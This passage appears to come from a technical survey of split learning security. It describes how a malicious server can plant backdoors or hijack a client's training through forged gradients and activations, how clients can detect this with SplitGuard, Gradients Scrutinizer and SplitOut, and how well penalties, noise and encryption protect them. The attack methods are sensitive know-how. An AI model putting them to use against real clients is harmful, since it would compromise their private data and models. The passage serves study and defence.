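An FSHA server extracts private information from the smashed data during training, so it can let the agreed task fail if the client doesn't notice. A backdoor is useful only after training, when somebody runs the finished model on an input that contains the trigger, so the model has to work well enough for the client to keep it.

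Shabbir and colleagues write the attacker's objective as the sum of two losses:

L = mean ℓ(F(x), y) + λ · mean ℓ(F(x′), t)

Here x is an ordinary input with its correct label y, x′ is an input with the trigger, t is the class the attacker wants the model to predict, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The losses are computed on different inputs, so a network with enough capacity can make both small.

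FSHA and the agreed task, by contrast, require different activations from the same client. If a server trained the one-weight client on the average of ½(z − 3)² and ½(z − 4)², the activation would end at 3.5, which minimizes neither loss. In their SplitOut experiments, Erdoğan and colleagues averaged the FSHA loss with the agreed task's loss, and the attack became less effective.

### What the server cannot show the client

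To plant a backdoor, an attacker usually adds the trigger to some training images and changes their labels to the target class. A split learning server can't do this, because the images and the first layers are on the client's machine. It can change its own layers, the activations it feeds into them, and the gradient it sends back. If it receives the labels, it can also change them before computing the loss.

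Adding a second weight to the one-weight client shows why the gradient is a poor way to implant a backdoor. Let f = wx + vb, where b is 1 if the image contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The client's gradient for v is g · b. None of the client's own images contain the trigger, so b is always 0 and v never changes, whatever gradient g the server sends.

Real triggers are less distinct from the rest of the image. The weights that respond to a white square also respond to other bright shapes, so a forged gradient can change how f reacts to the trigger, but only by changing how f processes clean images.

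However, the server doesn't always need to change f. If v happens to start at 0.5, the trigger raises the activation by 0.5 without any training. With many activations, the server may be able to train its own layers to detect such a trace. Server-side attacks therefore train the server's layers to detect the traces f already passes on, steer f to pass on more, or do both.

### Poisoning the server's layers during training

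Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, tested two methods in label-sharing split learning. They assumed a strong attacker, a server that knew the architecture of f and had a dataset as large as each client's and drawn from the same distribution.

In the first method, the server runs a surrogate client on data that includes triggered images. It averages the surrogate's loss with the honest client's loss and back-propagates the result to both. This design may be weak because the surrogate's loss doesn't depend on the honest client's activations, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. By the chain rule, the honest client should receive only a scaled-down gradient of its own loss, and the backdoor can influence f only indirectly, by changing the server's layers.

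The results fit this explanation. On MNIST, the attack success rate (the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class) reached 100%. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that handwritten digits are so simple that a few client layers pass the trigger on without being trained to. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack mostly failed, although the best runs reached about 79%. The attack tended to do worse when the client held more layers. These runs used a large trigger of 8 × 8 pixels. In early tests with a 4 × 4 trigger, the best result on MNIST was 30%.

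The second method puts an autoencoder between the client and the server's layers. The server trains it to make the activations of clean images resemble those of triggered images, then passes half of the client's activations through it. The model kept its accuracy on clean images, but the backdoor's success rate was close to zero.

Tajalli and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for the difficulty. Each weight's update depends on the activations entering its layer as well as on the gradient. To change f exactly as triggered images would, the server would have to correct for the different activations at every layer, and it can't calculate the correction without seeing the input. This argument rules out an exact copy of ordinary poisoning, but the server might still produce the same behaviour with different weights.

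*IBAS* (Xi, Peng and Tang, 2025) had much more success by forging activations. Its server also receives the labels, but doesn't know the client's architecture. The server uses public images to train a "parrot" model that imitates f, then runs images containing the trigger through the parrot. During split training, it replaces a few of the client's activations with the parrot's and changes their labels to the target class. The forged activations pass through the server's layers with the real ones, so the loss and the gradient sent to the client reflect both the agreed task and the backdoor.

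In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the server replaced one activation in each batch of 32. Across four kinds of trigger, the backdoor succeeded on 78% to 99% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images fell from 87.2% to between 84.2% and 86.3%. The success rate depended on how well the parrot imitated the client's network. When the parrot had one convolutional layer and the client had three, the rate fell below 20% for every trigger.

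Xi and colleagues conclude that the attack teaches the client's layers the backdoor task, but their experiments measure the whole network and don't separate the client's contribution from the server's. The client still applies every gradient to a clean image. The parrot's activations closely resemble the client's, so a server trained on them might recognise the trigger even if f had learned little about it.

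### Steering the client towards a shadow model

The attack closest to FSHA is in *Chronic Poisoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). Like a parrot, its shadow model is a server-side stand-in for f, trained on triggered images, but the server then uses a discriminator to make f behave like the shadow model. *How to backdoor split learning* (2023), by several of the same researchers, had introduced the idea of steering the client.

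The newer attack, called SFI, has three stages:

1. **Steal.** The client and server train on the agreed task as usual. Between rounds of client training, the server trains the shadow model to work with its own layers, using a small dataset that includes triggered images.
2. **Finetune.** Without the client, the server trains the shadow model and its own layers together until they handle both the agreed task and the backdoor well.
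3. **Implant.** The server sends the client gradients from two losses. One comes from a discriminator and pulls the client's activations towards the shadow model's, and the other comes from the agreed task.

Yu and colleagues added the second loss because FSHA's method alone would make the client lose what it had learned. Accuracy would then drop sharply at the start of the last stage, which might expose the attack. The server keeps its own layers fixed during this stage, so any improvement in the backdoor must come from changes to f. This makes SFI better evidence than IBAS that forged gradients can help put a backdoor into the client's layers.

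The server needed 500 to 2,500 images, sampled from the same source as the clients' data, and no knowledge of the client's model. Across four datasets and two cut positions, the backdoor succeeded on 87% to 97% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images fell by 3 to 6 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with the later cut, it fell from 93.9% to 88.2%.

A client with no unattacked run to compare against might not notice such a loss. But the attack doesn't fully preserve the agreed task, probably because the discriminator pushes f to imitate a model that the server trained on far less data.

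Liu and colleagues list SFI among attacks for servers that have no labels. But as Yu and colleagues describe it, the server uses the client's labels to compute the agreed loss in the first and third stages. If the client kept its labels private, the server would need another way to keep training the model on the agreed task.

### A backdoor that needs no hijacking

*Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) attacks the label-private arrangement without forging anything during training. The server follows the protocol and records the smashed data from the last pass.

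The server first trains an imitation of f on public data by matching its activations to the recorded ones, much as the passive attacks FORA and SDAR do. It can then use the imitation to estimate how the trigger changes the smashed data.

The server has no labels, so it groups the outputs of its own layers into clusters and uses public examples of the target class to find the matching cluster. It then adjusts its layers so that activations with the trigger produce an output near the centre of that cluster, while other activations produce the same outputs as before. The client's unchanged final layers then misclassify inputs with the trigger as the target class.

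Pu and colleagues tested three networks on three datasets, assuming that the server knew the client's architecture. The backdoor succeeded on 75% to 100% of triggered images and lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. When the server didn't know the architecture, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was around 70% to 75% for two of the networks, and accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points for all three.

The imitation didn't have to be very good. The attack worked on one CIFAR-10 model even though replacing the client's first layers with the imitation lowered the model's accuracy from 81% to 55%.

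An earlier version of the paper, *A Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Without-Label-Sharing Split Learning* (2024), called the method SBAT. SBAT and Dullahan are the same work, although Khan and Michalas list them as two attacks.

The server sends no forged gradients, so a client can't detect the attack by inspecting gradients during training. However, this backdoor disappears if the client replaces the attacker's layers, as does the one planted from one stage of a language-model pipeline. If the server still runs those layers when the model is in use, it could also change the outputs directly, without a backdoor. A backdoor is more useful if the server hands its layers over, or if the person exploiting it controls only the input, as someone standing in front of a face-recognition camera does.

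### Comparing the backdoors

The table gives the main results that each research team reported for its own attack. The figures for Dullahan assume a known client architecture.

| Attack | What the server has | Does it receive labels? | Datasets | Attack success | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate client | Client's architecture, similar data | Yes | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Up to 100% on MNIST, mostly low on the others | Often small, large in some settings |
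| Autoencoder | Client's architecture, similar data | Yes | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Mostly near zero | Almost none |
| SFI | 500 to 2,500 similar images | Yes | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 87% to 97% | 3 to 6 points |
| IBAS | 10,000 similar images | Yes | CIFAR-10 | 78% to 99% | 1 to 3 points |
| Dullahan | Client's architecture, 5,000 to 6,000 similar images | No | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 75% to 100% | At most 1.2 points |

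The teams used different networks, triggers and cuts, so small differences between the rows mean little. Only Xi and colleagues compared the attacks directly. They reran three of the earlier ones on CIFAR-10 and got very different results. With a simple patch as the trigger, SFI left the model with 39% accuracy on clean images, whereas Yu and colleagues had reported about 90%. The autoencoder attack had a 92% success rate and left 10% accuracy, the opposite pattern from the original study.

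These reruns also show why a success rate should be reported with accuracy. With another trigger, SFI scored 100% success and exactly 10% accuracy. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that assigned every image to the target class would get the same scores. Either the earlier attacks are fragile or the reruns used unsuitable settings, and no independent team seems to have settled which.

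The position of the cut also affects the attacks differently. Tajalli and colleagues' surrogate client usually did worse when the client held more layers. SFI did better on all four datasets when Yu and colleagues moved one more block of layers to the client, and they attribute the improvement to the extra room for encoding the trigger. This difference makes sense if the surrogate-client attack relies on f passing the trigger on by chance, while SFI trains f to do so. However, Yu and colleagues tested only two cuts, both near the input, so their result is weak evidence of how SFI performs when the client holds much more of the network.

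A server that adds its own objective or changes activations and labels is malicious, though Yu et al. and Xi et al. describe their servers as semi-honest because the servers' messages look normal to the client. Only Dullahan's server follows the protocol during training.

Much recent work on defending split learning against backdoors assumes that the clients are the attackers. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) and *SecureSplit* (2026) both describe backdoors as planted by malicious clients who alter their data or activations. *ZORRO* (2025) studies the label-private arrangement and assumes that the server won't collude with malicious clients, because the server's reputation would suffer if an attack became public. That assumption may be reasonable for a large cloud provider, but it doesn't protect a client from a server that is willing to take the risk or that an outsider has compromised.

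## How a client can detect that its training has been hijacked

When a server discards the response gradient, the gradient g that it sends to f no longer responds to the client's labels.

In the first round of the dummy-network example, the one-weight client sends z = 2, the server returns u = 2, and the label is 3. An honest server with the same middle weight would return g = −1. If the label were 5, r and g would both be −3. The hijacking server, which is steering z towards 4, returns g = −2 for either label.

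Published detectors look either for this missing influence of the labels or for more general differences between forged and honest gradients.

### Why loss and accuracy are poor evidence

A falling loss doesn't show that g is genuine, because a dummy network can produce one. The client could instead train its own small classifier on its smashed data, expecting hijacked activations to be useless for the agreed task. While developing SplitGuard, Erdoğan and colleagues tested this idea by fitting a single linear layer to the client's activations, first with an honest server and then with one that trained the network on random labels.

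| Dataset | Accuracy of the client's classifier, honest server | Accuracy, server using random labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.5% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.3% | 8.9% |

The classifier did about equally well in both cases, so a client can't detect the malicious server from the classifier's accuracy. The activations should be at least as informative under FSHA, because the server needs to reconstruct images from them.

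### SplitGuard: sending wrong labels on purpose

SplitGuard, released in 2021, was the first method for detecting training hijacking. To use it, the client occasionally trains on wrong labels and measures whether the gradients change.

1. The client trains normally for the first few batches (20 on MNIST, 50 on CIFAR-10), because an untrained model is about equally wrong whatever the labels are.
2. After that, it turns some batches into fake ones by giving a chosen share of the examples random labels. In the main tests, each batch had a 10% chance of being fake, and a fake batch had all its labels randomised.
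3. The client back-propagates as usual and records the gradient for its first layer. It puts gradients from fake batches in a set F and splits the regular ones at random between R₁ and R₂. It doesn't update its weights on fake batches.
4. After each fake batch, it computes a score from the three sets.

If the server is honest, fake gradients should be longer than regular ones and point in a different direction, since wrong labels push the model away from what it has learned. Let d(A, B) be the difference between the average lengths of the gradients in two sets, and θ(A, B) the angle between the sums of the two sets. With R for all the regular gradients and ε for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the client computes

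S = [θ(F, R) · d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) · d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂) + ε]

The second product measures how much two random groups of regular gradients differ by chance. The client then converts S to a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 / (1 + e^(−αS)))^β

where α = 7 and β = 1 in the tests. Suppose the fake gradients differ from the regular ones by an angle of 1.2 radians and a length of 3, while the two regular groups differ by 0.3 radians and 0.5. Then S is about 0.99 and the score is 0.999. If the server ignores labels, the fake gradients should differ from the regular ones only by chance, so S is near 0 and the score is near 0.5.

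Erdoğan and colleagues treated scores below 0.9 as suspicious and tried several rules for deciding when to stop training. The fastest rule used only the latest score. The most cautious rule averaged the scores in groups of five and took a majority vote among the groups. Both detected FSHA in all 100 attacked runs on each dataset, but they differed in how often they flagged an honest server.

| Dataset | False alarms, fastest rule | False alarms, voting rule | Share of the first pass completed before the voting rule caught FSHA |
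|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0% | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9% | 0% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 2% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 11% | 65% |

Most of the false alarms came from harder tasks, where an honest model takes longer to learn enough for wrong labels to matter. Waiting helps the client avoid false alarms but gives the attacker more time. On CIFAR-10, the voting rule took about 550 batches to detect the attack. By then, the attacker's images still lacked the distinguishing features of the originals, while at the point where the fastest rule detected the attack, they were little more than noise.

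SplitGuard adds little overhead. It lengthened a pass over CIFAR-10 from 19.7 to 24.2 seconds, and its memory use doesn't grow during training because the client keeps only running totals. The larger concern is accuracy, because the server's layers also train on the fake batches, which an honest server isn't told to skip. In tests, the loss was small. After three passes, a CIFAR-10 model trained with fully randomised fake batches reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 64.2% without SplitGuard, and other datasets showed no consistent loss.

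SplitGuard also caught every run in which the server sent the average of the FSHA gradient and the honest gradient. But Fu and colleagues later showed that their SplitSpy attack can defeat SplitGuard.

### Gradients Scrutinizer: comparing examples with the same label

Fu and colleagues responded with a passive detector, Gradients Scrutinizer, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2023. The client trains on its real labels throughout and only inspects the gradients it receives, so the detector can't harm honest training and the server receives nothing unusual.

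When a model learns to classify, two pictures of cats usually need similar corrections, while a cat and a lorry need different ones. The client therefore takes the separate gradient for each example in a batch and computes the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It groups the results into same-label and different-label pairs and computes three measures:

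- **Gap, G.** The average similarity of same-label pairs minus that of different-label pairs. Honest training should give a larger gap.
- **Fitting error, E.** How far the two averages stray from smooth quadratic curves fitted to their values over the steps so far. Training against a discriminator is usually less stable, so hijacking should give a larger error.
- **Overlap, V.** The shared part of the two groups' ranges, divided by their combined range, after removing extreme values. Hijacking should give more overlap.

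The detector combines them as

score = σ(6 · (G^0.8 · Ê · V̂ − 0.8))

Ê = −ln(9E + e⁻³)

V̂ = −ln(0.1V + e⁻¹)

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) that SplitGuard also uses. For example, a gap of 0.5, a fitting error of 0.01 and an overlap of 0.2 give a score of 0.83. A gap of 0.02, an error of 0.05 and an overlap of 0.9 give 0.01. The client suspects hijacking if the score is below 0.49. The researchers chose the constants and threshold on Fashion-MNIST and then used them unchanged on the other datasets.

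The client starts scoring at step 50 and decides from a window of ten scores, so the earliest possible decision is at step 59. Gradients Scrutinizer detected FSHA at that step on all four main datasets. The table compares the mean squared error of the attacker's reconstructions at step 59 with the error when nobody stopped the attack.

| Dataset | Error at detection | Error if undetected |
|---|---|---|
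| MNIST | 0.762 | 0.133 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.533 | 0.172 |
| CelebA | 0.616 | 0.223 |
| ImageNet | 0.552 | 0.289 |

When the detector caught the attack, the reconstructions revealed nothing meaningful about the private images. The detector also worked at several cut positions, with splitfed learning, and against SplitSpy and the more stable Wasserstein version of FSHA. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, by a separate team, reports that the detector easily caught FSHA.

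Small batches make the measures noisier because they contain fewer pairs to compare. With ten equally common classes, a batch of 64 contains 2,016 pairs, about 200 of which share a label, while a batch of 16 contains only 120 pairs, about 12 of which share a label. Detection still worked with batches of 16, but the scores fluctuated more. Uneven class sizes weakened detection on MNIST and made no obvious difference on CIFAR-10. A client whose task is to predict a quantity, such as a person's age, would first have to group its examples into classes.

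Fu and colleagues also tried four attacks designed to evade their detector, Gradients Scrutinizer. One mixed honest gradients with forged ones, another alternated between them, and two made the attacker's networks depend on the labels. The detector caught all four on every main dataset before the server could recover anything meaningful. Using three measures helped, because the gap and overlap did poorly against one of the label-dependent attacks on MNIST, and the fitting error did poorly against the Wasserstein version of FSHA on CIFAR-10.

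### A gap in the proof

Fu and colleagues support their detector with a proof that hijacked and honest gradients differ in principle. According to the proof, the average gradient under FSHA is the same for every class because the gradient formula contains no label. In honest training, the class averages must differ, or the model could not learn to separate the classes.

A loss that doesn't use labels can still produce gradients that differ by class, because it depends on the activations, which differ by class. Suppose every example of one class has z = 2, every example of the other has z = −2, and the server uses the label-free loss ½z². The gradients are then 2 and −2, so same-label pairs have a cosine similarity of 1 and different-label pairs have a cosine similarity of −1, the largest possible gap.

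FSHA's loss also breaks the rule. With the simplest discriminator, which uses z itself as its score, the forged gradient is −D(z), where D(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is −0.88 for the first class and −0.12 for the second, so the averages differ even though the server never used a label.

In that case the detector would still find no gap, because the gradients differ only in length and cosine similarity ignores length. A deeper discriminator can also send different classes in different directions. For two equally common classes with average gradients μ₁ and μ₂, the inner product of two gradients is larger for same-label pairs than for different-label pairs by, on average,

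½ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

This holds for any server, honest or malicious. The detector therefore depends on the classes being further apart in honest training than under the attack. They were in all the published tests, but this is an experimental finding about certain attacks on images. The proof doesn't extend it to other objectives. A server trying to infer an attribute closely related to the labels might produce a large gap between classes without seeing any labels.

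The argument about honest training is also incomplete. A gradient changes the weights of f, and so the activations of many examples at once, but the argument treats it as if it changed the activations directly. The server's layers can also learn to separate classes that f does not, so a small gap between classes at the cut doesn't prove that the model isn't learning.

### SplitOut: comparing with simulated honest gradients

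A split learning client usually has only one server, so it can't compare several the way *SENTINEL* compares workers on the same stage. In SplitOut (2023), the client instead generates honest gradients itself. Before split training begins, it trains the whole network locally on a small part of its data, often 1%, and stores the gradients that reach f. It then uses the local outlier factor, a standard outlier detection method, to test whether the server's gradients are outliers relative to the stored ones.

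The method compares how crowded the space is around a new gradient p with how crowded it is around p's neighbours. It finds the k stored gradients closest to p and computes

reach(p, q) = max(distance from p to q, distance from q to its own k-th nearest neighbour)

density(p) = 1 / (average of reach(p, q) over the k neighbours q)

LOF(p) = (average density of the k neighbours) / density(p)

(The SplitOut paper prints the k-th neighbour distance of p in the first formula. The version here is the standard one, which the software library scikit-learn uses.)

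A score near 1 means that p is in about as crowded a region as its neighbours, and a much higher score means that p is an outlier. Suppose the client has stored three one-number gradients, 0, 1 and 2, and k = 2. A new gradient of 1.5 scores about 0.9, while a gradient of 10 scores about 5. The client raises an alarm when most of the last ten gradients are outliers.

With 1% of the data, the client stored only nine gradients on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. Erdoğan and colleagues' method, SplitOut, still detected FSHA, SplitSpy and a backdoor attack in all 100 runs on each of four datasets, by about the tenth batch. When the server averaged the FSHA loss with the honest loss, SplitOut detected the attack in at least 98% of runs. It raised no false alarms on the two MNIST sets, but flagged the honest server in 2% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. With half the data, it raised no false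 alarms on any of the datasets.

The client needs the vote over ten gradients on harder tasks. When it judged each gradient alone, using 1% of its data, it falsely accused the honest server in 98% of CIFAR-10 runs.

This method works because honest gradients lie close together, while hijacked ones are spread widely around them. Hijacked gradients are even further from one another than from honest ones. The results also depended on the outlier detector. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the stored gradients, wrongly flagged every honest server on CIFAR-10 as malicious until the client used at least 75% of its data.

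SplitOut's main drawback is that the client has to run the entire network, if only briefly. This is feasible for a hospital with a small image classifier, but not for a company that uses split learning because a language model doesn't fit on its hardware. The client also needs at least a rough knowledge of the server's architecture. In one test, the client simulated a network of 1.8 million weights while the real one had 3.3 million. SplitOut still caught every attack, but even using 75% of its data, the client wrongly flagged the honest server in 4% of CIFAR-10 runs.

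The stored gradients also become outdated as the model learns. Erdoğan and colleagues tested an attack that started in the second pass over the data, while the client relied on gradients stored during the first. With 1% of the data, the client accused every honest server. With half the data, it caught every attack and raised no false alarms, but with all the data it caught only 78% of attacks. A client would have trouble choosing the right amount without knowing when an attack might start.

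### How the three detectors compare

| Detector | Extra work for the client | When it caught FSHA on CIFAR-10 | False alarms on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGuard, voting rule | Occasional batches with wrong labels | About batch 550 | 2% |
| Gradients Scrutinizer | Comparing every pair of gradients in a batch | Batch 59 | No rate over repeated runs |
| SplitOut, 1% of the data | Training the whole network briefly | About batch 10 | 2% |

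The times are not strictly comparable because the experiments used different networks and step sizes. Fu and colleagues used the original FSHA settings, with a step size of 0.00001 for f, while the SplitOut tests used 0.001. The larger step size lets the server change f much more in each round.

Detection has advanced little since 2023. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues lists the same three methods for detecting a hijacking server. Attackers have kept working on evasion. Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025 URVFL Undetectable Data Reconstruction Attack on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attacker with access to the labels who evaded the best existing detectors in vertical federated learning, a related method in which the parties hold different information about the same people.

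### When the client keeps its labels

The three detectors' developers all describe the label-private arrangement, but none of them tested their detector in it. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) did test SplitOut there, and found that it raised no alarm when the server added a small second objective to the honest gradient. The server in that test still passed on the effect of the client's response, so the result doesn't show how well SplitOut would detect FSHA in this arrangement.

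In principle, all three methods should work here too. The client has the labels and receives g, which is all that Gradients Scrutinizer needs. For SplitGuard, the client would compute the loss on random labels itself, and an honest server would pass the effect on through r. Erdoğan and colleagues strongly recommend keeping the labels from the server, because it then can't measure the model's accuracy and would find it harder to recognise a fake batch.

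The response gradient may still reveal the fake batch. Suppose the final layers only compute the loss, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to three classes. If the first label is correct, the response gradient is (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05). If the client randomly replaces that label with the second one, the gradient is (0.9, −0.95, 0.05), about ten times as long. A batch full of such large gradients would look unusual.

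### Checking the gradient against the server's outputs

A client that keeps its labels can also check whether the server's output u is consistent with the gradient g, since it receives both. In an honest round, both come from the same function, s. In a hijacked round with a dummy network, u comes from the dummy network and g from an unrelated objective, so the two should disagree. This check seems to be unpublished, so we derive it here from the chain rule. It has not been tested on a real network.

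Let d be a small change to the smashed data, called a probe. The server's output changes by approximately

s(z + d) − s(z) ≈ (∂u/∂z) · d

Taking the inner product of both sides with r gives r · (∂u/∂z) · d on the right. An honest server returns g = r · ∂u/∂z, so

g · d ≈ r · (s(z + d) − s(z))

The client knows every quantity in this formula. It chooses d, computes r, and receives g and s(z) during the round. It gets s(z + d) by sending z + d to the server as if it were ordinary smashed data.

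In the dummy-network example, z = 2, r = −1 and the server's weight a is 1. With d = 0.1, the output rises from 2 to 2.1, so the right side is −1 × 0.1 = −0.1. The honest gradient of −1 gives −0.1 on the left and passes, while the forged gradient of −2 gives −0.2 and fails. The client doesn't need to know a or have a copy of the server's layers.

With real smashed data, z contains thousands of numbers and the client would choose d at random. If the forged gradient differs from the honest one by a vector δ, the two sides of the formula differ by about δ · d. A random probe is very unlikely to be exactly at right angles to δ, so even one probe can reveal a large forgery. Several probes would make the test more reliable.

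### Limits of the consistency check

The server normally updates its weights after each round, so an honest server can fail the check if the client sends z and z + d in different rounds. In the example, an honest update raises a from 1 to 1.2. If the client then sends the probe z + d, the output is 1.2 × 2.1 = 2.52, and the right side becomes −0.52 instead of −0.1. The client should therefore put z and z + d in the same batch, so that the server runs both with the same weights.

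The probe also has to be the right size. Suppose the server's layers compute z². At z = 2, a probe of 0.1 changes the output by 0.41, while the derivative predicts 0.4, an error of 2.5%. A probe of 0.01 reduces the error to 0.25%, but if the probe is too small, rounding errors will hide the change. The check would therefore catch a server that replaces the gradient more easily than it would catch one that adds a small amount to it. If the addition were 1% of the gradient's length, a typical mismatch would also be about 1%, which the error from a large probe could hide.

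Some ordinary layers would also cause mismatches. With dropout, z and z + d would effectively pass through different networks. Batch normalisation makes each output depend on the other examples in the batch. The client and server would have to agree to turn these features off or hold them fixed during a check, so the server would know when to expect one.

Adding one probe to a batch of 64 increases the server's work and the traffic by about 1.6%, while probing every example doubles both. Checking a few examples at random would keep the overhead low, provided the server can't tell which ones they are.

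That condition may be difficult to meet. A probe is almost a copy of another example in its batch, so a server could find it by looking for near-duplicates and behave honestly only on it. The client's response could also reveal the probe, as zero gradients revealed the decoy rows in the system that Politis and Pappas examined. A client should therefore include its probes in the loss and return a normal response gradient for them.

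Passing the check shows only that g matches the function that produced the server's outputs. The server could still have trained that function for another purpose, as in the backdoor attacks that alter only the attacker's own layers. The check also doesn't work directly if the client shares its labels, because the client then sees neither u nor r. If the server returned its predictions, the client could compute the loss and use the same formula.

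### Proving the server's work with cryptography

A more demanding approach requires the server to prove that it computed the gradient correctly. Alaa and colleagues propose doing this with zk-SNARKs, short cryptographic proofs that show a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. The server attaches a proof to each gradient it returns, and the client discards the gradient if the proof is missing or invalid. If the proof covered the entire calculation, the client would not need to guess from statistics or hide its probes.

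The calculation they describe is much narrower than that. It proves the equation

W′ = W + K · U

where W and W′ are the model's values before and after an update, K is a weight for each participant, and U is the private update. The equation shows that someone added the update correctly, but says nothing about how the server obtained U. A malicious server could prove it just as easily for a forged gradient. To rule out hijacking, the proof would have to cover the server's forward pass and back-propagation, and tie both to the smashed data and response gradient that the client sent.

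Such a proof would require far more computation. Alaa and colleagues tested calculations with 500, 700 and 1,000 variables, and the proofs slowed training every time. The deepest client in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments sent 4,096 activations for a single small image, and the proof would also have to cover the multiplications inside the server's layers.

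## Limiting the server's control: noise, regularisation, encryption and fixed client layers

A client can also try to limit the effect of a forged gradient, whether or not it detects one. A defence's success depends mostly on who chooses the objective that trains the first layers, f. Penalties, clipping and noise weaken or blur the server's gradient, but the server still chooses the objective. Local losses and frozen layers prevent the server from choosing it. Encryption hides the client's activations, but the server still computes the gradient.

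Such measures can protect confidentiality (the server can't learn the private data) or integrity (the client's layers learn the agreed task). Many protect only one.

### Penalising activations that resemble the data

A defence called NoPeek adds a penalty when the smashed data depends too closely on the private data. The client and server together minimise

α₁ · DCOR(x, f(x)) + α₂ · TASK(y, s(f(x)))

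where TASK is the agreed loss, and α₁ and α₂ set the balance. DCOR is the distance correlation, a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 1. The client computes it for each batch as follows.

1. It measures the distance between every pair of inputs and between the matching pair of activations, which gives two tables.
2. It centres each table by subtracting the row average and the column average from every entry and adding the overall average. Call the results A and B.
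3. It computes DCOR² = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Bᵢⱼ²).

The result is high if inputs that are far apart also have activations that are far apart. The penalty should therefore push f to discard information the task doesn't need. If α₁ is too high, f also discards useful information, and accuracy falls.

Pasquini and colleagues thought this defence reasonable against a passive server but found it ineffective against hijacking. The client can compute the penalty alone, so its update is

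θ ← θ − η · (α₁ · ∂DCOR/∂θ + Jᵀg)

The server supplies g, so it controls both the second loss and its weight, α₂.

They tested the penalty against FSHA on MNIST, with values of α₁ from 100 to 10,000. At 100 it made no difference to the attack. It hindered the attack only at very high values, where it outweighed everything else and would also have stopped an honest server from training a useful model. When the attacker multiplied its own loss by 25, even the extreme penalties stopped working.

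The one-weight client shows why. Distance correlation is no use with a single activation, because wx has a distance correlation of 1 with x for any w except 0. Suppose instead that the client's penalty is ½αz², which pulls the activation towards 0, and the server's loss is ½c(z − 4)². The combined loss is lowest at

z = 4c / (α + c)

With α = 9 and c = 1, the activation ends at 0.4, far from the server's target of 4. If the server raises c to 25, the activation ends at 2.9. The client can raise α in response, but the server can always raise c again.

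The server can also satisfy both the penalty and the attack by steering f towards a suitable target feature space. Pasquini and colleagues describe one that has a low distance correlation with the images but still lets the decoder reconstruct them precisely. They add that the penalty doesn't prevent attribute inference, probably because a single attribute accounts for very little of the dependence that the penalty measures.

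### Clipping the server's gradient

The obvious response to a server that scales up its gradient is to limit the gradient's length:

g ← g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

where C is the longest gradient the client accepts. This limits how hard the server can pull in one round but doesn't change the direction. In the one-weight example with C = 1, the client shortens the first three forged gradients to −1. After three rounds w is 1.6, compared with 1.784 without clipping. From then on the forged gradients are shorter than the limit, and w still tends to 2.

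Clipping is more useful with a penalty, because it prevents the server from multiplying its loss by 25. But it also limits honest gradients, and Pasquini and colleagues object that this weakens the agreed task's contribution and makes the model less useful, though they give no measurements. If C is high enough for an honest server to train f despite the penalty, a malicious server can send gradients just as large. The client gains only if the attacker's objective needs larger gradients than the agreed task. The MNIST test gives little reason to expect that, because without scaling, the penalty stopped FSHA only at values that would have ruined honest training.

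### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an algorithm releases. A randomised algorithm M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outputs S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. The usual way to train a network under this definition is DP-SGD. For each example, the trainer computes the gradient with respect to the weights and clips it to a fixed maximum length. It sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise and updates the weights.

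Gawron and Stubbings had the client train f with a differentially private optimiser while the server ran FSHA. Liu and colleagues report that this lowered reconstruction accuracy and delayed the data leak. But the attack still reached low reconstruction errors, and Gawron and Stubbings concluded that differential privacy was not an effective protection in this setting.

One reason is that DP-SGD only limits what someone can learn about a record from the trained weights of f. The FSHA server never sees those weights and instead reads the smashed data, which the client computes from the raw images in every round.

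The noise also does little to prevent steering, because its direction changes randomly each round while the forged gradient keeps pulling towards the same objective. Over 10,000 rounds, a steady pull adds up to 10,000 times its size in one round, while independent noise adds up to only about 100 times.

Adding noise to the smashed data would protect what the server receives, but the server can weaken this defence through its control over the training of the client's network f. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the activations of two images differ by 2. If the server trains f to increase that difference to 20, the same noise hides very little. The client therefore has to limit the size of its activations as well.

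Repeated training passes also help the attacker, because the client sends each image's activations once per pass, with fresh noise each time. If f changes little between passes, the attacker can cut the noise to a tenth by averaging 100 noisy copies. The client can add more noise to compensate, but an honest server has to train on the same noisy activations. *Make Split, not Hijack* cites earlier experiments in which differential privacy greatly reduced the accuracy of split models.

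### Encrypted activations

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the client can read. It would stop FSHA from reconstructing images, because the server has to read the smashed data to decode it.

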